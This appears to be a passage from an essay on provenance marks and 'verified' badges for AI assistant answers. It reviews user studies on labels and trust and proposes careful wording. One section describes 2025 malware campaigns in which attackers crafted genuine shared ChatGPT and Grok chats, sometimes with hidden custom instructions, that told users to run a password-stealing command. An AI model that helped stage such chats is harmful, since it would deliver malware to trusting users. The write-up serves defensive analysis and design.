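| Honest item with a history marked "invalid" | −1.14 | −1.24 |

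The honest items in the table come from feeds that mixed normal histories with incomplete and invalid ones. In feeds where every history was normal, trust in honest items didn't change significantly.

These results are better for provenance marks than the objection would predict. A normal history made people only slightly more trusting, and when it showed that someone had combined several images, they believed the deception less. But one sign of misplaced trust is that, for unedited lifestyle items, agreement with the claims rose by 0.21 points while the ratings came no closer to the truth on average. This suggests that the history also made people believe a false claim about a genuine picture. One of the study's items was a real photograph of a meteor, with the false claim that it had fallen into a volcano. A signed answer with the wrong dose is similar, because the answer is genuine but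 the claim is false.

Everyone saw the feed without marks first, so seeing the posts a second time may explain part of the changes. The comparison between kinds of mark is more reliable, because the team assigned people to feeds at random. Trust in one authentic news image fell by 1.13 points more when its history was marked "invalid" than when the same history looked normal.

Participants rated their understanding of the marks at 4.11 out of 5, but their comments showed confusion. One asked for "green for trustworthy, red for untrustworthy, grey for unsure", as if the software had judged the picture rather than the record of its history. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of provenance information with the credibility of the content.

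A larger study of AI labels found the same confusion. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and EU whether claims in social media posts were true. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, a second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

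The label indicated only how an image was made, but participants used it to decide whether the claim was true. They rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image and 82.1% of false claims with an unlabelled one. But the groups that saw labels were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to accept false claims with human-made ones.

The team measured the overall result with a standard score for telling two things apart:

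*d*′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, and someone who accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones scores about 0.5. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so the labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

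### What an AI's name does to a text

A mark from Example AI also reveals that a machine wrote the text, which can make people trust it less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults, though the label had few wider effects.

But the label may not change how people respond to the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This is evidence against the premise that people act on what they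 think a mark means, at least for opinions on policy.

The effect of a label also depends on what people believe about the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles.

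None of these studies named a particular assistant or compared a proven answer with a doubtful one. Example AI's name may make the brother trust an answer less if he has to choose between it and his doctor's, but more if he uses Example AI every day and would otherwise have an anonymous text.

### Genuine chats that spread malware

In December 2025, security companies reported attacks that relied on trust in an assistant's name. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes a Mac user who searched Google for a way to free disk space. Two results near the top led to shared conversations, one on ChatGPT's website and one on Grok's. Both looked like ordinary troubleshooting advice, but an attacker had created them. The user opened the ChatGPT page, copied a command from it and ran it. The command installed AMOS, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Huntress found similar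 results for several other searches about storage on a Mac.

Kaspersky, another security company, found a version that used paid search ads, according to Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025). People who searched for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, saw a link to what seemed to be its installation guide. The page was on OpenAI's own site, but it was a shared chat. Kroll's *New AMOS infection vector highlights risks around AI adoption* describes a similar attack that presented the harmful command as the fix for a common technical fault, and says the attack exploited users' trust in the ChatGPT brand.

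Checking where these pages came from would have made them look safer, because the address was right, the site's certificate was valid, and the pages really came from the provider. If OpenAI had signed its answers, the attacker could have had a valid signature on this answer too.

The Huntress case shows that at least one person followed harmful advice on a provider's genuine site, though Huntress gives no number of victims. The case doesn't show how much the site's name contributed, because Huntress also lists the high search ranking, the familiar look of a chat and the plausible instructions as reasons for the user's trust. Its conclusion that "platform trust does not automatically transfer to user-generated content" also applies to authenticity marks. A shared chat looks like the provider's own advice, but the person who shared it chose the question and could have chosen it to produce that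 exact answer.

Showing the question would help a careful reader only if the attacker hadn't hidden the instruction, for instance in ChatGPT's custom instructions.

### What people conclude from a missing mark

When some items have a mark, people also draw conclusions about the unmarked ones. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In the first of two studies, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, the researchers put a warning on half of the false ones.

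On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines received an average rating of 0.220 when no headlines carried warnings. When some did, the average fell to 0.187 for false headlines with a warning but rose to 0.229 for those without one. True headlines without a warning also rose, from 0.530 to 0.542. Of the participants who saw warnings and were asked about the headlines without one, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified those headlines.

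David Rand, who worked on the study, told MIT News that this inference is "actually perfectly rational", because a headline without a warning might have passed a check. If he is right, clearer marks might remove the effect where better education wouldn't.

The second study tested that idea by asking 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones.

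With only "FALSE" stamps, people were willing to share 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% in the group without stamps. But with both "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps, the odds that someone would share an unstamped headline were about 20% lower than in the group without stamps, whether the headline was true or false.

An authenticity mark on an assistant's answer is more like the "TRUE" stamp, since it is a positive mark that many genuine answers will lack. People who get used to it may therefore become more suspicious of unmarked answers. That would protect them from some fakes, but it would also hurt honest people whose proof an app had deleted. If few proofs survived copying, these honest people would outnumber the forgers.

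The comparison has limits. Pennycook and colleagues' stamps stated whether a headline was true, and no group saw only "TRUE" stamps. The researchers also explained the stamps in advance and told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Someone who scrolls past a quoted answer gets no such explanation and doesn't know how many genuine answers have a proof.

A failed proof may damage trust more than a missing one. In Feng and colleagues' study, the word "invalid" lowered trust in honest items by more than a point. A word processor that changes a straight apostrophe to a curly one could trigger the same warning on an honest quotation.

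### Who draws the badge

A badge is just a picture, so a forger can copy it. Websites have long put padlock images on their own pages to suggest that they are secure, which they can do without any check. Hunt objects in *padlock icon must die* that this abuses people's trust in the browser's padlock. The browser shows its own icon only after checking the site's certificate.

Anyone can put "Verified: Example AI" under an invented answer on a web page, and a badge in a screenshot proves nothing. A badge is evidence only if the reader's own browser, phone or messaging app checks the proof and shows the result in a place the sender can't control.

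Even then, readers have to know which parts of the screen the sender can't control. SquareX's fake sidebar imitated a part of the browser itself, and the extensions that LayerX found could cover a whole page. Thompson and colleagues also tested several ways of making the address bar easier to read by showing 1,180 Americans a Google login page at a false address. They found no significant difference between the designs and concluded that browsers should rely less on passive signs of safety and more on active warnings, such as a page that interrupts the user.

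Active warnings, which interrupt the user, suit websites better than assistants' answers. A browser can interrupt a visit to a known fraudulent site, but an app that interrupted its user over every answer without a proof would mostly warn about genuine answers, and users would soon learn to dismiss the warning. An interruption makes more sense when the app has the signed original and can detect that someone changed a number in the copy.

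A reader can avoid being fooled by a forged badge by starting the check himself. If the brother opens Example AI's checking page from his own bookmark and pastes in the text and its proof, the sender cannot show him a false result. Few people will do this for an ordinary message, so the method is more useful to a journalist or a lawyer.

The check itself also has to be sound. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that C2PA's current specifications do not meet their stated security goals. The paper warned that the system could mislead users and policymakers who rely on it too early, and advised against using it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

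### Wording that states only what was checked

"Verified" is a poor word for a valid signature because it leaves out what the software verified. The table lists more exact alternatives for Example AI's answers. They are based on what each proof can establish, but nobody appears to have tested them on readers.

| What the software found | Suggested wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature on the question and answer | "Example AI's service sent this reply to the question below. This does not mean the reply is correct." | "Verified" |
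| A valid signature on the answer alone | "Example AI's service sent this text. We don't know what the user asked." | "Example AI says" |
| A watermark | "Much of this wording probably came from Example AI. Someone may have changed it since." | "Written by Example AI" |
| A signed original that differs from the text | "This text differs from the signed reply. The differences are marked." | "Invalid" |
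| No proof | "This text has no proof of origin. Many genuine quotations have none." | "Possible fake" |

The evidence on whether wording matters is mixed. Feng and colleagues compared "Content Credentials", "Content Attribution", "Content History" and "Content Provenance" as names for their mark and found no significant difference in trust or understanding. But all four names are abstract, and none describes what the software checked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites work by Gamage and colleagues, who found that the wording, position and look of an AI label change what people take it to mean.

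A fuller explanation can also backfire. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed participants the panel behind the padlock, where they read that the connection was secure. Although the panel is more exact than an icon, it made people more willing to buy from the unfamiliar shop, including those who had seen no padlock. They seem to have treated an accurate fact about the connection as a reason to trust the seller. The statement "Example AI's service sent this reply" could have the same effect, so the suggested wording also includes a warning that the reply may be wrong.

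That warning has to appear next to the answer because so few people open a panel to read more. Many of Feng and colleagues' participants wanted stronger colours, but the team suggests that early versions could leave colour out, because people take it as a judgement of the content. A green tick beside the dose would probably weaken much of the effect of the careful wording.

### Whether marks do more harm than good

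The evidence that marks help is about as strong as the evidence that they mislead. In Feng and colleagues' study, the editing history moved people's ratings of the two deceptive combined items almost a point closer to the truth. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, "TRUE" stamps raised the share of true headlines that people would consider sharing from 40.9% to 46.0%. (This second result supports marks that fact-checkers award for truth more than marks of origin.)

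Marks of origin are most useful when people want to know what an assistant said and already doubt that it was right. The advice in the faked Google overview about leaving dogs in cars was obviously bad, so readers only needed to know whether Google had given it. If a real answer were that bad, a valid mark on it would be evidence against the company, and readers would be right to rely on the mark.

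Whether the harm exceeds the benefit depends on numbers that nobody has measured, but a rough calculation shows which ones matter. Suppose 10,000 people each read one quoted answer. Of these answers, 1,000 are harmful fakes, and 450 of the 9,000 genuine ones contain a dangerous mistake. Marks make the readers of those 450 answers more likely to follow them, by *m* percentage points. They make the readers of the fakes less likely to follow them, by *f* points, because a fake has no mark. The marks then do more harm than good if

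450 × *m* > 1,000 × *f*,

which means that *m* has to be more than about 2.2 times *f*. If *m* is 2 and *f* is 1, the marks cause 9 people to follow bad advice and stop 10. If *m* is 3, they cause 13 or 14 and still stop only 10.

Both effects shrink when genuine answers lose their mark. If only 5% keep it, about 22 of the 450 dangerous ones still have it, but readers also have little reason to doubt a fake for lacking one.

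The calculation so far assumes that dangerous genuine answers arise by accident, but the malware attacks show that people also create them on purpose. If attackers added 1,000 malicious chats with valid marks, and 1,000 more people read them, the marks would do more harm than good once *m* exceeded about 0.7 times *f*. The objection is therefore strongest where strangers can publish genuine answers to a large audience, as they can with shared links that appear in search results. It is much weaker for a journalist checking a disputed quotation, because she knows the proof shows only that the assistant produced the words.

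This favours making proofs easy to check without putting a prominent tick on every answer. A journalist or a court could still use the proofs, and hasty readers would have no badge to misread, though they would also get less protection from fakes. On pages that strangers can publish, the provider could reduce the risk further by stating above the chat that a user created it and by warning readers before they copy a command.
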